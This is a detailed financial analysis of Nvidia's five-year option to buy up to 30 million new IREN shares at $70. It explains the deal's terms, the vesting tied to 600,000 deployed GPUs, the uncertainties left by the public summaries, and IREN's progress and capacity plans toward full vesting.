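# Nvidia's option to buy 30 million IREN shares at $70: terms, value and effect on IREN

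## The two companies, the May 2026 deal and how a share option works

On 7 May 2026 IREN, an Australian company that runs data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), gave the American chip maker Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million new IREN shares over the following five years. Nvidia would pay $70 a share, whatever the market price on the day it buys. It can buy the shares only as IREN installs Nvidia processors at its sites, and can buy all 30 million only once IREN has installed 600,000 of the processors.

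A right like this is a share option. IREN calls it a "right to purchase" or "investment rights"; Davis Polk, the law firm that advised IREN, calls it "purchase rights" in *IREN $2.1 billion private placement*; and journalists often call it a "warrant".

### IREN and Nvidia

IREN began as Iris Energy, an Australian Bitcoin miner, according to Quartz's May 2026 report on the deal. A Bitcoin miner runs buildings full of specialised machines that compete to process transactions in the currency and earn new coins as a reward. Those machines can't be used for AI, but the sites can, because an AI data centre also needs land, a very large grid connection and buildings that can get rid of heat, which can take years to put in place. Daniel Roberts, who founded the company with William Roberts and runs it with him, told investors on 7 May that this had been the idea from the start, eight years earlier,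 because demand for computing can leap overnight while power and construction cannot. The transcript of the call is in IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the American market regulator on 8 May. A founder's account of his own foresight calls for some caution, and the company still earned 97% of its revenue from Bitcoin in the year to June 2025.

Since then IREN has been removing mining hardware, refitting the buildings and installing GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. It is a "neocloud", a company that buys GPUs in bulk and rents out their computing power. Its revenue shifted quickly, mostly after the deal with Nvidia. The figures below for the first two quarters come from IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 27 August, and those for the third from Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*.

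| Quarter ending | AI cloud revenue | Bitcoin mining revenue | AI share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $33.6m | $111.2m | 23% |
| 30 June 2026 | $70.5m | $66.7m | 51% |
| 30 September 2026 | $200m | $28m | 88% |

Nvidia took its option on a company that, in its latest results, still drew more than three-quarters of its revenue from Bitcoin. IREN wrote down its assets by $638.8 million in the year to June 2026, mainly for mining machines retired in the conversion. These non-cash write-downs account for most of its $702.6 million net loss.

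In May, IREN counted 5 gigawatts of secured power supply across Texas, Oklahoma, British Columbia and Spain (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). Most of that is an entitlement to electricity that no data centre uses yet. IREN aimed to have 480 megawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026, a little under a tenth of the total. Its largest customer is Microsoft, under a $9.7 billion contract. In August, IREN handed over the first of four liquid-cooled installations it is building for Microsoft at Childress, Texas. Smaller customers include the AI companies Cohere and Perplexity.

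Nvidia supplies the chips for this business. The Microsoft installations at Childress use Nvidia's GB300 systems, the older air-cooled buildings are getting its Blackwell GPUs, and IREN is designing its next Texas campus, Sweetwater, for the Vera Rubin generation that follows. Nvidia is also a customer, since it has agreed to rent computing from IREN. It may become a shareholder too, but the option gives it shares only if it exercises it.

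When IREN installs more Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia sells more hardware and moves closer to being able to use its option. Roberts presented this to investors as an advantage, calling Nvidia "a partner who wins as we deliver". That is fair but incomplete. Nvidia's gain from selling the chips does not depend on IREN's share price, so it could profit from IREN without ever buying a share. Once the chips are in place, its gain from the option depends almost entirely on that price. Nvidia has made similar arrangements with a number of its suppliers and customers. In the same week, according to Quartz, it secured a right to invest up to $3.2 billion in the glass maker Corning.

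### Three announcements on one day

IREN and Nvidia issued a joint release on 7 May about what they called a strategic partnership. IREN separately published its quarterly results, which included other news. Together, the two documents cover an option, a statement of intent and a commercial contract. Much of the confusion about the deal comes from treating these three as one.

The option appears in both. In the joint release, NVIDIA (2026) and IREN described it as "a right to invest up to $2.1 billion", subject to regulatory and other conditions. IREN must issue the shares if the conditions are met and Nvidia asks for them, but Nvidia can let the five years run out without buying any.

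In the statement of intent, the companies say they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" of data centres across IREN's sites "over time". The data centres would be based on DSX, Nvidia's standard design for what it calls AI factories. The companies expect the 2-gigawatt Sweetwater site to be the showpiece. The wording sets no minimum and no date, and 5 gigawatts is all the power that IREN had secured. The release contains no budget and no order for chips. A buyer or lender could not enforce any of this, and IREN warns in the release's legal notice that its forward-looking statements are "neither promises nor guarantees".

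The contract is much more definite. Nvidia will rent computing from IREN for five years, for a total of about $3.4 billion, to run its internal AI and research work. The joint release does not mention the contract, but the terms are in IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 7 May, which has the results release attached. The computing will run on air-cooled Blackwell GPUs in 60 megawatts of existing buildings at Childress, with service building up from early 2027. IREN will also manage the machines for Nvidia, using software from Mirantis, a cloud-software company it was then acquiring. IREN has not disclosed how many GPUs the contract involves. When a Goldman Sachs analyst asked on the results call, the chief commercial officer, Kent Draper, gave only the megawatts.

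Spread evenly over five years, the $3.4 billion comes to $680 million a year, which IREN rounds to $0.7 billion. The deal immediately made Nvidia a large customer. In May, IREN reported $3.1 billion in annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) under contract, including $1.9 billion from Microsoft and $0.7 billion from Nvidia. ARR is IREN's measure of contracted GPU prices scaled up to a full year. It is not accounting revenue, and IREN warned that some of the total earns nothing until the GPUs have arrived, passed their tests and gone into service.

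Of the three, only the cloud contract commits Nvidia to future payments to IREN, and those are for a working service. IREN must therefore pay for Nvidia's chips before Nvidia starts to rent them. IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, said on the call that refitting the Childress buildings would cost fairly little, and that IREN was looking at debt and other sources of finance for the GPUs.

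It is reasonable to see the option, the cloud contract and the wider partnership as a package. Davis Polk described IREN as issuing the option "in connection with" the agreement to provide GPU services at Childress, and Roberts called the cloud contract the first step in the wider partnership. But it is easy to assume, mistakenly, that an obligation in one part applies to another. On the results call, an analyst from the investment bank Needham asked how IREN would finance the Nvidia deal, which he took to be "around five gigawatts". Lewis answered about the Childress contract, which at 60 megawatts is just over 1% of that. Roberts then addressed the 5 gigawatts separately, saying that the spending would build up over years. He added that IREN and Nvidia were discussing other forms of support in case IREN needed them, but gave no details.

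Press accounts have tended to describe the option as a promise, although it leaves Nvidia to decide whether to invest. The Next Web's *NVIDIA takes $2.1bn warrant in IREN* begins with the statement that Nvidia "will invest up to $2.1bn", though its next paragraph explains that this was no ordinary purchase of shares. Four months later Jadeja (2026), in *Could IREN Become the Next Nvidia-Backed AI Winner?*, credited IREN with "a direct NVIDIA investment commitment", which is wrong if it refers to the option. IREN is partly to blame. On the call, Roberts spoke of "the $2.1 billion NVIDIA investment" just before he explained that the rights would become usable only in stages, and the relevant footnote in the results release begins "The investment will be made".

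### How an option works

Suppose a bakery chain has 100 shares trading at $8 each. It gives its oven supplier an option to buy ten new shares at $10 each within the next five years. The supplier can buy five of them once the chain has installed 50 of the supplier's ovens, and the other five once it has installed 100.

The $10 is the *exercise price*. The supplier *exercises* the option by paying that price and receiving the shares. Part of an option *vests*, or becomes usable, when a stated condition is met, so half of the supplier's option has vested at 50 ovens.

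While the shares trade at $8 the option is *out of the money*: nobody sensible pays $10 for something on sale at $8. If they rise to $15 it is *in the money*, by $5 a share. Vesting and the share price are separate hurdles, and the supplier has to clear both. With 100 ovens installed and the shares at $8, it holds a fully vested option that it has no reason to exercise. With the shares at $15 and only 20 ovens installed, it has an attractive option that it cannot touch. (An option that is out of the money can still be worth something, because the price may recover before the five years are up.)

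Suppose all 100 ovens are in, the shares trade at $15 and the supplier exercises in full. It pays the chain $100 for ten new shares, which brings the total to 110. Someone who holds ten shares now owns 9.1% of the company instead of 10%, a reduction called *dilution*.

There is a cost in money as well, and it depends on the gap between the market price and the exercise price. The chain was worth 100 × $15 = $1,500. It now has $100 more in cash, so each share is worth

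$1,600 ÷ 110 ≈ $14.55.

The existing holders have lost about 45 cents a share, or $45 between them, and the supplier has gained the same amount, since it paid $100 for shares now worth about $145. If the supplier had paid the full $15 a share, the existing holders' percentage stake would have fallen just as far, but each share would still have been worth $15. In a real market, investors who knew about the option would probably have paid less for the shares beforehand, so the loss would not all come on the day of exercise.

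### Where the $2.1 billion comes from

For IREN the arithmetic is one line:

30,000,000 shares × $70 = $2,100,000,000.

On the announced terms, IREN could receive at most $2.1 billion from the option. In a footnote to its results release, IREN described the sum as the gross proceeds of a private placement, meaning a sale of shares to a chosen buyer instead of the public, "if fully exercised and subject to any regulatory limitations". IREN would get $700 million if Nvidia exercised the option for 10 million shares, and nothing if Nvidia never exercised it.

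Nvidia would pay $2.1 billion to exercise the full option whatever the share price. At $100 a share, it would receive shares worth $3 billion. The $2.1 billion therefore does not measure the option's value to Nvidia, which depends on how far above $70 the shares might go and how much of the option has vested by then. Adding it to the $3.4 billion to get a $5.5 billion deal also makes little sense, because the $3.4 billion is payment for a service that IREN has contracted to provide, while the $2.1 billion is the price of shares Nvidia may never buy.

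Nvidia would not have wanted to buy IREN shares at $70 on the day of the announcement. They closed at $56.85 and rose about 9% in late trading, to roughly $62, The Next Web reported. At the closing price, 30 million shares would have cost about $1.7 billion, some $395 million less than under the option, assuming Nvidia could have bought that many without pushing up the price. The shares have since fallen much further below $70, to $21.64 in early November, according to InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis*.

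## What the contract documents say

The contract for the option is a Securities Purchase Agreement, the usual form for a private placement. IREN named the agreement in the second footnote to its results release of 7 May 2026 but did not file it as an exhibit to that day's Form 8-K. The announced terms come from summaries in the two press releases, Daniel Roberts's remarks on the results call, and a short notice by Davis Polk.

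The summaries agree where they overlap, but few of the conditions appear in more than one summary. The most demanding condition, the 600,000 GPUs, appears only in Roberts's remarks to investors.

| Term | Content | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | Up to 30 million ordinary shares | Both releases; Davis Polk's notice |
| Adjustments | The number can change under the option's own terms | Footnote to the results release |
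| Exercise price | $70 a share | Both releases |
| Life | Five years | Both releases |
| Regulatory conditions | Mentioned, with no regulator named | Both releases |
| Vesting | As Nvidia GPUs go into IREN's sites, complete at 600,000 | Results call |
| Form of sale | Private placement | Footnote; Davis Polk's notice |
| Governing contract | Securities Purchase Agreement | Footnote |

Both 8-Ks state that IREN "furnished" the results release and the call transcript to the regulator instead of "filing" them. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents, but not in furnished ones. The general ban on securities fraud covers both, so IREN had good reason to describe the option accurately. But if a summary differs from the agreement, the agreement determines what Nvidia can buy.

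### Shares, price and term

IREN's footnote gives the number as 30,000,000 shares, "subject to certain adjustments". Options usually include mechanical adjustments for events such as stock splits. If IREN split every share in two, 30 million shares at $70 would become 60 million at $35. Nvidia would still pay $2.1 billion for the same fraction of the company, so other shareholders would be no worse off.

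They would mind a clause that lowers the exercise price whenever the company sells new shares more cheaply. Take an invented company with 300 million shares and an option outstanding at $70, which then sells 60 million new shares at $20. Under the harshest version of such a clause, a "full ratchet", the exercise price drops to $20. A milder version, the weighted average, asks how many shares the same $1.2 billion would have bought at $70 (about 17.1 million) and scales the price down accordingly:

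$70 × (300 + 17.1) ÷ (300 + 60) ≈ $61.67.

Because IREN's shares trade far below $70, it matters a lot whether the agreement contains this kind of price protection. The wording suggests it does not, since the footnote applies the adjustments to the number of shares and both releases give the $70 without qualification. Price protection is also more typical of small companies short of money than of a deal like this one. Still, treating $70 as fixed for five years relies on an inference from half a sentence.

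None of the documents gives an expiry date for the option, and their wording leaves it unclear when the five years start. The body of the results release says IREN "issued" the option to Nvidia, which suggests that it expires around 7 May 2031. The footnote says IREN "has agreed to sell" it, which could also mean that IREN will issue the option later, once some condition is met, and that the five years will start then. May 2031 is the better guess, because the joint release also says "issued" and Davis Polk refers to the "issuance" of the rights.

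### The regulatory conditions

Both releases describe Nvidia's right as "subject to certain conditions including regulatory". The word "including" implies other conditions, and Roberts named one on the call. Neither release lists the rest.

The regulatory part probably refers to American merger law, which requires a buyer to notify the antitrust authorities and wait before acquiring a large block of voting shares. Australia's rules on foreign investment may also apply. The footnote's phrase "any regulatory limitations" could mean a cap on the number of shares as well as a delay.

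If Nvidia needs approval only once, at the start, the approval process would probably be finished long before Nvidia had many shares to buy. If it needs approval each time it exercises part of the option, it would have to decide to buy some weeks before it could get the shares, and IREN's volatile share price could fall back below $70 in the meantime.

### The 600,000-GPU condition

In his prepared remarks on 7 May, Roberts told investors that Nvidia's rights vest only as its GPUs are deployed "across IREN campuses", and that Nvidia gets the full right only once the number deployed reaches 600,000. Asked later about finance, he said Nvidia could invest "as we commission GPUs". The transcript that IREN furnished the next day contains nothing further on vesting. IREN and Nvidia's joint release does not mention vesting, so someone who read only the release could easily take regulatory approval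 for the main condition.

The 600,000-GPU figure is probably reliable, because Roberts gave it in a prepared speech and IREN then sent the text to the regulator. He also said the option vests "as" GPUs are deployed, which implies that it vests in stages rather than all at once at 600,000. It would be unwise to infer more from his wording, because he chose it for a general audience and used two different verbs for the event that triggers vesting.

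The condition is large by IREN's standards, at four times the 150,000 GPUs it planned to have by the end of 2026. It does not require the 5 gigawatts in the joint release. IREN's 2026 plan puts those 150,000 GPUs in 480 megawatts of capacity, or 3.2 kilowatts for each GPU. At that rate 600,000 GPUs would need

600,000 × 3.2 kW = 1.92 gigawatts.

Later chips will probably each draw more power, which would raise the figure. Still, the option could vest in full while a large part of the 5 gigawatts is unbuilt.

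### What vesting in stages might look like

None of the summaries gives the size of the stages. The simplest assumption is that the option vests in proportion to the number of GPUs, *n*, up to the limit of 600,000:

vested shares = 30,000,000 × *n* ÷ 600,000 = 50 × *n*.

For each GPU, Nvidia could then buy 50 shares for $3,500. For 150,000 GPUs, it could buy 7.5 million shares, and IREN would receive $525 million if Nvidia bought them all. These figures are only an illustration. The agreement may well release shares in steps, which are easier to administer, and the choice of steps makes the most difference early on.

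| Assumed vesting rule | Vested at 150,000 GPUs | Vested at 300,000 GPUs | Vested at 450,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 7.5m shares | 15m shares | 22.5m shares |
| 5m shares per 100,000 GPUs | 5m shares | 15m shares | 20m shares |
| 10m shares per 200,000 GPUs | None | 10m shares | 20m shares |

At 150,000 GPUs, IREN could receive at most $525 million under the first rule, $350 million under the second and nothing under the third. The agreement could also reserve a larger share of the option for the last stages, leaving Nvidia with less of it than under any of these rules until late in the programme.

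### What counts as a deployed GPU

On the same call, Roberts listed installation, commissioning and customer delivery of GPUs as separate steps. These can be months apart. IREN was already commissioning Horizon 1, the first Microsoft installation, in early May, about three months before the handover. Nvidia's option vests earlier if "deployed" means installed in a rack. If it means accepted by a customer, a late or failed test would delay vesting.

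The agreement also has to define a GPU. A Blackwell GPU is a single package that contains two large pieces of silicon, and counting the pieces would double the total. Over five years IREN will also install newer models that each do far more computing. If each still counted as one GPU, progress towards 600,000 could slow even while IREN's computing power rose quickly. Weighting the count by computing power would speed up progress, because each newer GPU would count for more.

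IREN may go into what its results release calls "colocation", in which a tenant rents the building and power and brings its own machines. Roberts's phrase refers to where the GPUs are installed, so a tenant's Nvidia GPUs at Sweetwater would seem to count toward vesting, though IREN would earn much less from them than from its own. The same reading covers GPUs that IREN buys from a server maker instead of directly from Nvidia. IREN (2026) reported in a further *Form 8-K* that one of its subsidiaries had signed a purchase agreement with Dell on 19 May. The reading would also cover the GPUs that Nvidia is going to rent at Childress, in which case Nvidia's own rental contract would move its option closer to vesting.

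Replacing GPUs raises a similar difficulty, and five years is long enough for it to matter. If IREN scraps 50,000 old GPUs and installs 50,000 new ones, the cumulative number deployed rises by 50,000, but the number on site stays the same.

### Whether earlier GPUs count

Where the count starts may matter more than any of these definitions. Two months before it gave Nvidia the option, IREN (2026) announced in *IREN Expands AI Cloud Capacity to 150,000 GPUs* that it had agreed to buy more than 50,000 Nvidia B300 GPUs, which would bring its planned fleet to 150,000. So it had already planned for a quarter of the 600,000.

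On the most generous reading, every Nvidia GPU at IREN's sites counts, whenever it arrived. Assuming proportional vesting, finishing the existing programme would then vest the full 7.5 million shares. If only GPUs that IREN deploys after 7 May 2026 count, the programme would vest somewhat fewer, because some of its GPUs were already running. If only GPUs that IREN ordered after that date count, it would vest none. IREN would need to deploy about 750,000 GPUs in all before the option vested completely.

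This affects how good a bargain the option was for IREN's shareholders. Roberts presented the vesting rule as proof that Nvidia's money was "directly tied to execution". That argument is most persuasive if the shares reward Nvidia for growth it helped bring about, and weaker if a quarter of them vest on GPUs that IREN was going to install anyway. His wording fits either of the first two rules, and perhaps loosely the third.

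### Other terms missing from the announcements

Terms missing from the summaries may still be public. American rules allow a company to file a material contract with its next periodic report, which for a contract signed in early May would be IREN's annual report for the year to June 2026. The rules also allow companies to redact commercially sensitive passages, and companies tend to redact terms such as vesting steps. The notes to IREN's quarterly and annual accounts are another likely place to find these terms. The highlights and explanatory notes in IREN's August results release do not mention the option or how much of it has vested.

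Nvidia's filings could eventually provide an independent check. An investor generally has to disclose its stake if it owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, counting any it could acquire within 60 days, including by exercising an option. Nvidia should therefore have to report its stake if the vested part of its option, together with any other IREN shares it held, passed 5%. A smaller holding might not be disclosed.

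The summaries don't specify what Nvidia paid for the option. In the footnote, IREN agrees to "sell" it, but the only sum mentioned is the $2.1 billion that Nvidia would pay later for the shares. Nvidia may have paid cash, a token amount or nothing for the option. Davis Polk's description links the option to the Childress rental contract, so IREN plausibly granted it to win Nvidia as a customer. In that case, the $3.4 billion overstates what IREN gets from the contract, because IREN gave up a valuable option in return (and may have to account for the option's value as a discount).

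Nor is it clear that Nvidia must pay in cash when it exercises. Many options allow "cashless" exercise, in which the holder gives up some of its shares instead of paying. Suppose the whole option has vested and IREN's shares trade at $100. Nvidia's gain is $30 a share, or $900 million in total, and under a cashless exercise it would receive that gain as shares:

30 million × ($100 − $70) ÷ $100 = 9 million shares.

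IREN would issue 9 million shares instead of 30 million, which would dilute its shareholders less, but it would receive no money. The references to $2.1 billion of "gross proceeds" make sense only for a cash exercise, but they do not rule out a cashless alternative. If there is one, IREN may never receive the money, even if Nvidia makes a large profit on the option.

Because this is a private placement, Nvidia would normally receive unregistered shares. Under the SEC's Rule 144, it would generally have to hold them for six months after a cash exercise before selling them on the open market, and it would bear the risk of a fall in the price during that time. Companies often agree to register such shares for resale, which would let Nvidia exercise the option and sell the shares within days.

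Nvidia might also be able to sell the option itself. A bank or hedge fund that bought it would want IREN's share price to rise, but couldn't supply IREN with GPUs or send it customers. Roberts describes Nvidia as a partner with a stake in IREN's progress, but that depends on Nvidia keeping the option, or at least on limits on transferring it or betting against the shares. In its legal notice to the joint release, Nvidia called the rights "long-term" and "strategic", which describes an intention but doesn't restrict a sale.

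If IREN were taken over, Nvidia's gain would depend partly on how the agreement treats unvested shares. Suppose a buyer bid $90 a share when IREN had deployed 150,000 GPUs. Assuming the option vests in proportion to GPUs deployed, it would have vested on 7.5 million shares, and Nvidia would gain $20 on each, or $150 million. Some agreements make the whole option vest when the company changes hands. If this one does, Nvidia would gain $600 million, and the extra $450 million would come from the bidder or, through a lower bid, from IREN's other shareholders. At a bid of $40, Nvidia would gain nothing by exercising the option immediately, but the agreement might still require the buyer to take over the option or pay Nvidia for the years remaining.

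Finally, the documents don't specify what happens to any unvested part of the option when the five years end. It would normally lapse, so reaching 600,000 GPUs in the summer of 2031 would be too late. An agreement can provide otherwise, for instance by extending the period if a regulator or a late chip delivery caused the delay. Since Nvidia makes the chips, IREN's shareholders would want to know who bears the consequences of late delivery.

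### What each company has to do

The 600,000 GPUs are a condition of the option, but nothing the companies have announced obliges IREN to reach that number. If IREN stopped at 200,000, two-thirds of Nvidia's right would stay locked, assuming it unlocks in proportion to the number of GPUs. IREN could install another maker's chips, but they would not count. The announcements also don't oblige Nvidia to supply 600,000 GPUs, to put IREN ahead of other buyers when chips are scarce, or to find customers for the GPUs.

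The option's value per GPU is too small to push either company strongly towards the target, or to make IREN delay to avoid issuing shares below the market price. At a share price of $100 and with proportional vesting, each additional GPU would let Nvidia buy 50 more shares at $30 below the market price, a gain of $1,500, roughly at the other shareholders' expense. In May, IREN forecast $1.8 billion of annualized run-rate revenue from about 74,000 GPUs in British Columbia and Childress, or about $24,000 a year per GPU. IREN would not give that up to save its shareholders a one-time $1,500. Nvidia earns far more than $1,500 from selling each GPU.

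The pace of vesting will depend on how quickly IREN finds customers, borrows money and finishes buildings, all of which it would need to do even without the option. The full agreement would specify exactly when Nvidia may buy shares at $70. Whether Nvidia buys them will also depend on whether IREN installs enough GPUs and whether Nvidia wants the shares at that point.

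## How far IREN's GPU deployments have come towards vesting

At the end of September 2026, IREN had roughly 40,000 Nvidia GPUs in service, about 7% of the 600,000 needed for the option to vest in full. The 40,000 is an estimate, because IREN reported its progress in megawatts and dollars rather than GPUs in its latest results.

### From order to customer

The announcements do not define "deployed", so IREN's progress towards vesting varies a lot depending on whether one counts the GPUs it has ordered, received, commissioned (installed and tested) or had accepted by a customer.

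IREN's GPU orders are well ahead of its deployments. In May, IREN planned to have 150,000 GPUs in 480 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, about 74,000 of them for customers other than Microsoft. Microsoft's share is 76,000 Nvidia GB300s, in four phases of 19,000, according to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary and transcript of an investor call in late 2025. The Dell order of May 2026 is in addition to these 150,000. IREN will pay Dell about $1.6 billion for machines to serve Nvidia's own contract at Childress, and aims to commission them in early 2027. It did not disclose the number of GPUs in the order. At $70,000 each, roughly what IREN budgeted for its March order, there would be about 23,000, for a total of some 173,000 GPUs on order or already delivered.

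The true total may be higher. IREN has ordered GPUs for an "additional" 0.3 gigawatts of computing load, according to a Chinese news report on its September-quarter results, 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). Computing load is the power drawn by the computers themselves, excluding cooling and electrical losses. If the 0.3 gigawatts are in addition to the 0.1 gigawatts already running, most of these GPUs are already counted in the orders above. If they are in addition to the whole 2026 plan, IREN has ordered 100,000 or more GPUs that it has not otherwise announced. The first reading fits better because, according to the same report, an initial 0.3 gigawatts is in the last phase of construction.

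The best source on deliveries is the results call of 5 November, which 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026) records in detail. Daniel Roberts described progress on the four Microsoft installations, Horizons 1 to 4. IREN had handed over Horizon 1 in August. In Horizon 2, the GPUs were in their racks, the power was on and Dell was commissioning the system. All the GPUs for Horizon 3 had arrived, and those for Horizon 4 were due within weeks. That makes 57,000 GPUs on site for Microsoft alone.

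The estimate of 40,000 GPUs in service is based on IREN's operating ARR, which was $1 billion at the end of September. IREN includes only commissioned GPUs that are under contract in that figure. The Microsoft contract brings in about $25,500 of revenue a year per GPU, and IREN's May forecast for its other GPUs works out at about $24,000. Dividing $1 billion by either gives about 40,000.

An estimate based on power gives a similar result. IREN had 93 megawatts of computing load in operation at the end of September, up from 41 in June. Horizon 1 accounts for 50 megawatts and 19,000 GPUs, or 2.6 kilowatts each. If the remaining GPUs drew as much, IREN would have about 35,000 in all. Earlier air-cooled GPUs generally draw less, so the real number is probably a little higher.

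| Stage | Basis | GPUs (approximate) | Share of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, including those delivered | 2026 plan plus Dell order for Nvidia's contract | 173,000 | 29% |
| On site | Horizons 1 to 3 plus other GPUs in service | 78,000 or more | 13% |
| Commissioned | Operating ARR of $1 billion | 40,000 | 7% |
| Accepted by a customer | No published figure | 40,000 at most | 7% at most |

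The on-site figure leaves out any GPUs waiting at the air-cooled sites in November, and Horizon 4's 19,000 may have arrived since. Acceptance is the hardest stage to establish. In August, IREN warned that testing and customer acceptance would continue for months after it delivered each data centre, so the handover of Horizon 1 did not by itself mean Microsoft had accepted every GPU. But Horizon 1 began operating during the quarter, as EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) noted, and it produced most of that quarter's revenue growth, so Microsoft has probably accepted at least a large part of it.

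If the option vests in proportion to commissioned GPUs, Nvidia could now buy about 2 million shares for $140 million. If GPUs count once they are delivered to the site, it could buy about 3.9 million. If only GPUs that IREN ordered after 7 May 2026 count, probably none of the option has vested, because the GPUs now in service almost certainly come from earlier orders.

### The Microsoft delay

In August, IREN expected to deliver Horizons 2 to 4 in the last quarter of 2026 and to have $4 billion of ARR in operation by 31 December. In November it moved the ARR target to 31 January 2027 and warned that it might not reach it until the end of February. EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) gave the same dates on 4 December.

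IREN blames the delay on a design change and supplier timing. According to Roberts, Microsoft took delivery of Horizon 1 and then asked IREN to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that all 200 megawatts could serve the newest frontier models. He said the extra spending was trivial, mainly on cables and labour, and that IREN would owe no penalties. How long the work takes depends on how quickly suppliers deliver.

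This is IREN's account of its largest customer's decision. The same day, Reuters reported that Microsoft was examining projects at IREN and other neoclouds more strictly, according to 金融界. Still, IREN has built Horizon 2 and has the GPUs for Horizon 3 on site, so the change of design is unlikely to be a cover for slow construction. It is harder to tell whether Microsoft will want more capacity from IREN after these four installations.

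The delay affects the option only if vesting depends on commissioning or acceptance. In that case, 57,000 GPUs, corresponding to 2.85 million shares under proportional vesting, would count a month or two later than planned. If installation is enough, many of them may count already.

ARR is also not a good guide to the number of GPUs. IREN has recently renewed contracts for its older H100 GPUs at twice the original price, which raises ARR without adding any GPUs. It could therefore pass $4 billion with fewer GPUs than it planned in May. It could also install all 150,000 and still miss the target because a customer is still testing.

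### The plan for 2027

IREN's May plan put its capacity at 1,210 megawatts in 2027. At the 3.2 kilowatts per GPU implied by the 2026 plan, that is room for

1,210,000 kW ÷ 3.2 kW ≈ 378,000 GPUs,

or 63% of the 600,000.

In August, IREN instead gave its targets as computing load, with cumulative totals of 0.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 0.8 by the end of 2027. These targets appear to describe the same programme as the May figures. In both years the computing load is a little under two-thirds of the May figure, and cooling, losses and spare capacity presumably make up the rest. IREN also plans to use some of the spare power at its Canadian sites for more liquid-cooled installations during 2027, which it does not include in the 0.8 gigawatts.

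The August figures allow a rough check on the 378,000. They put 150,000 GPUs in 0.3 gigawatts, or 2 kilowatts of computing load per GPU, and at that rate 0.8 gigawatts would hold 400,000. But the 0.3 is rounded, and the GB300s in Horizon 1 draw more than 2 kilowatts each. If the GPUs in the 0.5 gigawatts IREN adds in 2027 draw 2.6 kilowatts each, the total would be about 340,000.

An older estimate implies a higher number. In AllMind AI's *IREN Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, a transcript from the summer of 2025, IREN expected to fit more than 60,000 GB300s into 160 megawatts in British Columbia, or less than 2.7 kilowatts of site power each. At that density, 1,210 megawatts would hold about 450,000. I give this estimate little weight because IREN had yet to build the installations, but it suggests that 378,000 is not extreme.

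These calculations assume that IREN meets its construction targets and fills the buildings with GPUs. It has 0.8 gigawatts of computing load under construction. It also has the power, since its 1.54-gigawatt Sweetwater 1 site is already connected to the Texas grid. If the 173,000 is the number of GPUs ordered so far, IREN still has to buy about 205,000 to reach 378,000. Roberts said in November that IREN was deliberately not buying all of next year's GPUs in advance, and that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, would be extremely scarce in 2027.

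IREN cut its planned capital spending for the year to June 2027 but kept its capacity target for the end of that year. On the November call, Roberts gave two slightly different explanations for the cut. He told Greg Lewis of BTIG that it was purely a response to conditions in the financial markets. When Michael Ning of Goldman Sachs asked how the capacity target could stay the same, Roberts said that the cut reflected slower spending on IREN's longer-term pipeline of sites. These explanations can both be true, but if raising money stays difficult, the 2027 target would probably be affected too.

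IREN's record on Horizon 1 gives reason for both optimism and caution. Roberts said IREN took about 14 months from the start of construction to a working cluster that Nvidia had certified. The property firm JLL puts the industry average at 18 months for a 50-megawatt data centre without the GPUs. However, IREN said in the summer of 2025 that Horizon 1 was on schedule for the last quarter of that year, and Microsoft received it in August 2026. IREN gave the earlier date before the Microsoft contract and may have meant only the building, so it would be unfair to call the whole gap a delay.

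The targets are good evidence of what IREN intends to build and where, but weaker evidence of when customers will be using it. The 2027 targets don't include a number of GPUs, and IREN has given no capacity target for 2028, the earliest year in which it could plausibly reach 600,000 GPUs.

### Larger chips and other ways of counting

The estimate of 378,000 also assumes that later GPUs will need no more power than those in the 2026 plan. If every GPU IREN adds after 2026 needs 50% more, or 4.8 kilowatts of site power, the 730 megawatts planned for 2027 would power about 152,000 GPUs instead of 228,000, and IREN would end 2027 with about 302,000. Reaching 600,000 would take 2.6 gigawatts instead of 1.9. That is still well within the 5 gigawatts IREN has secured, but it would require much more building.

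Software could offset some of this. Anthony Lewis, the finance chief, told investors that IREN uses an Nvidia program that lets it install more GPUs than a site could run at full power at once. If all the GPUs near full power together, the program slows them down to keep the site within its power limit. He added that Nvidia was working on running its systems at higher temperatures, which would reduce the power needed for cooling and leave more for computing.

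The contract's definition of a GPU could have a much larger effect than either. If it counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package as a GPU, the 150,000 GPUs in the 2026 plan would count as nearly 300,000, and the option would vest in full during the second half of 2027 if IREN met its current targets. Nothing in Roberts's remarks suggests such a rule, and IREN's own figures count each package as one GPU.

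### When the option could vest in full

If IREN has 150,000 GPUs around the end of 2026 and 378,000 a year later, and then keeps adding GPUs at the 2027 rate, it would pass 600,000 at about the end of 2028. That is more than two years before the option's probable expiry in May 2031. The table below shows how the date moves under less favourable assumptions. A slip of one or two years delays the whole schedule by that amount.

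| Assumption | Plans hold | One-year slip | Two-year slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every GPU counts, at 3.2 kW each | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
| GPUs added after 2026 need 4.8 kW each | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2031 (too late) |
| Only GPUs ordered after 7 May 2026 count | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 (probably too late) |

The delay to the Microsoft installations is small on this scale. IREN could run two years late and still meet the condition, provided its earlier GPUs count and newer ones do not need much more power. If either assumption fails, a two-year delay would probably leave part of the option unvested at expiry.

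For the option to vest in full, IREN would have to go from 40,000 GPUs in service at the end of September 2026 to 600,000 by early May 2031, adding about 10,000 a month. In the September quarter, its best so far, it more than doubled its computing load by adding roughly 19,000 GPUs, or a little over 6,000 a month. At that pace it would have about 390,000 by May 2031, enough to vest nearly two-thirds of the option under a proportional rule. Full vesting would require a pace more than 50% faster, sustained for over four years. IREN could achieve this with the six sites it has under construction, but it has not yet delivered at several large sites at once.

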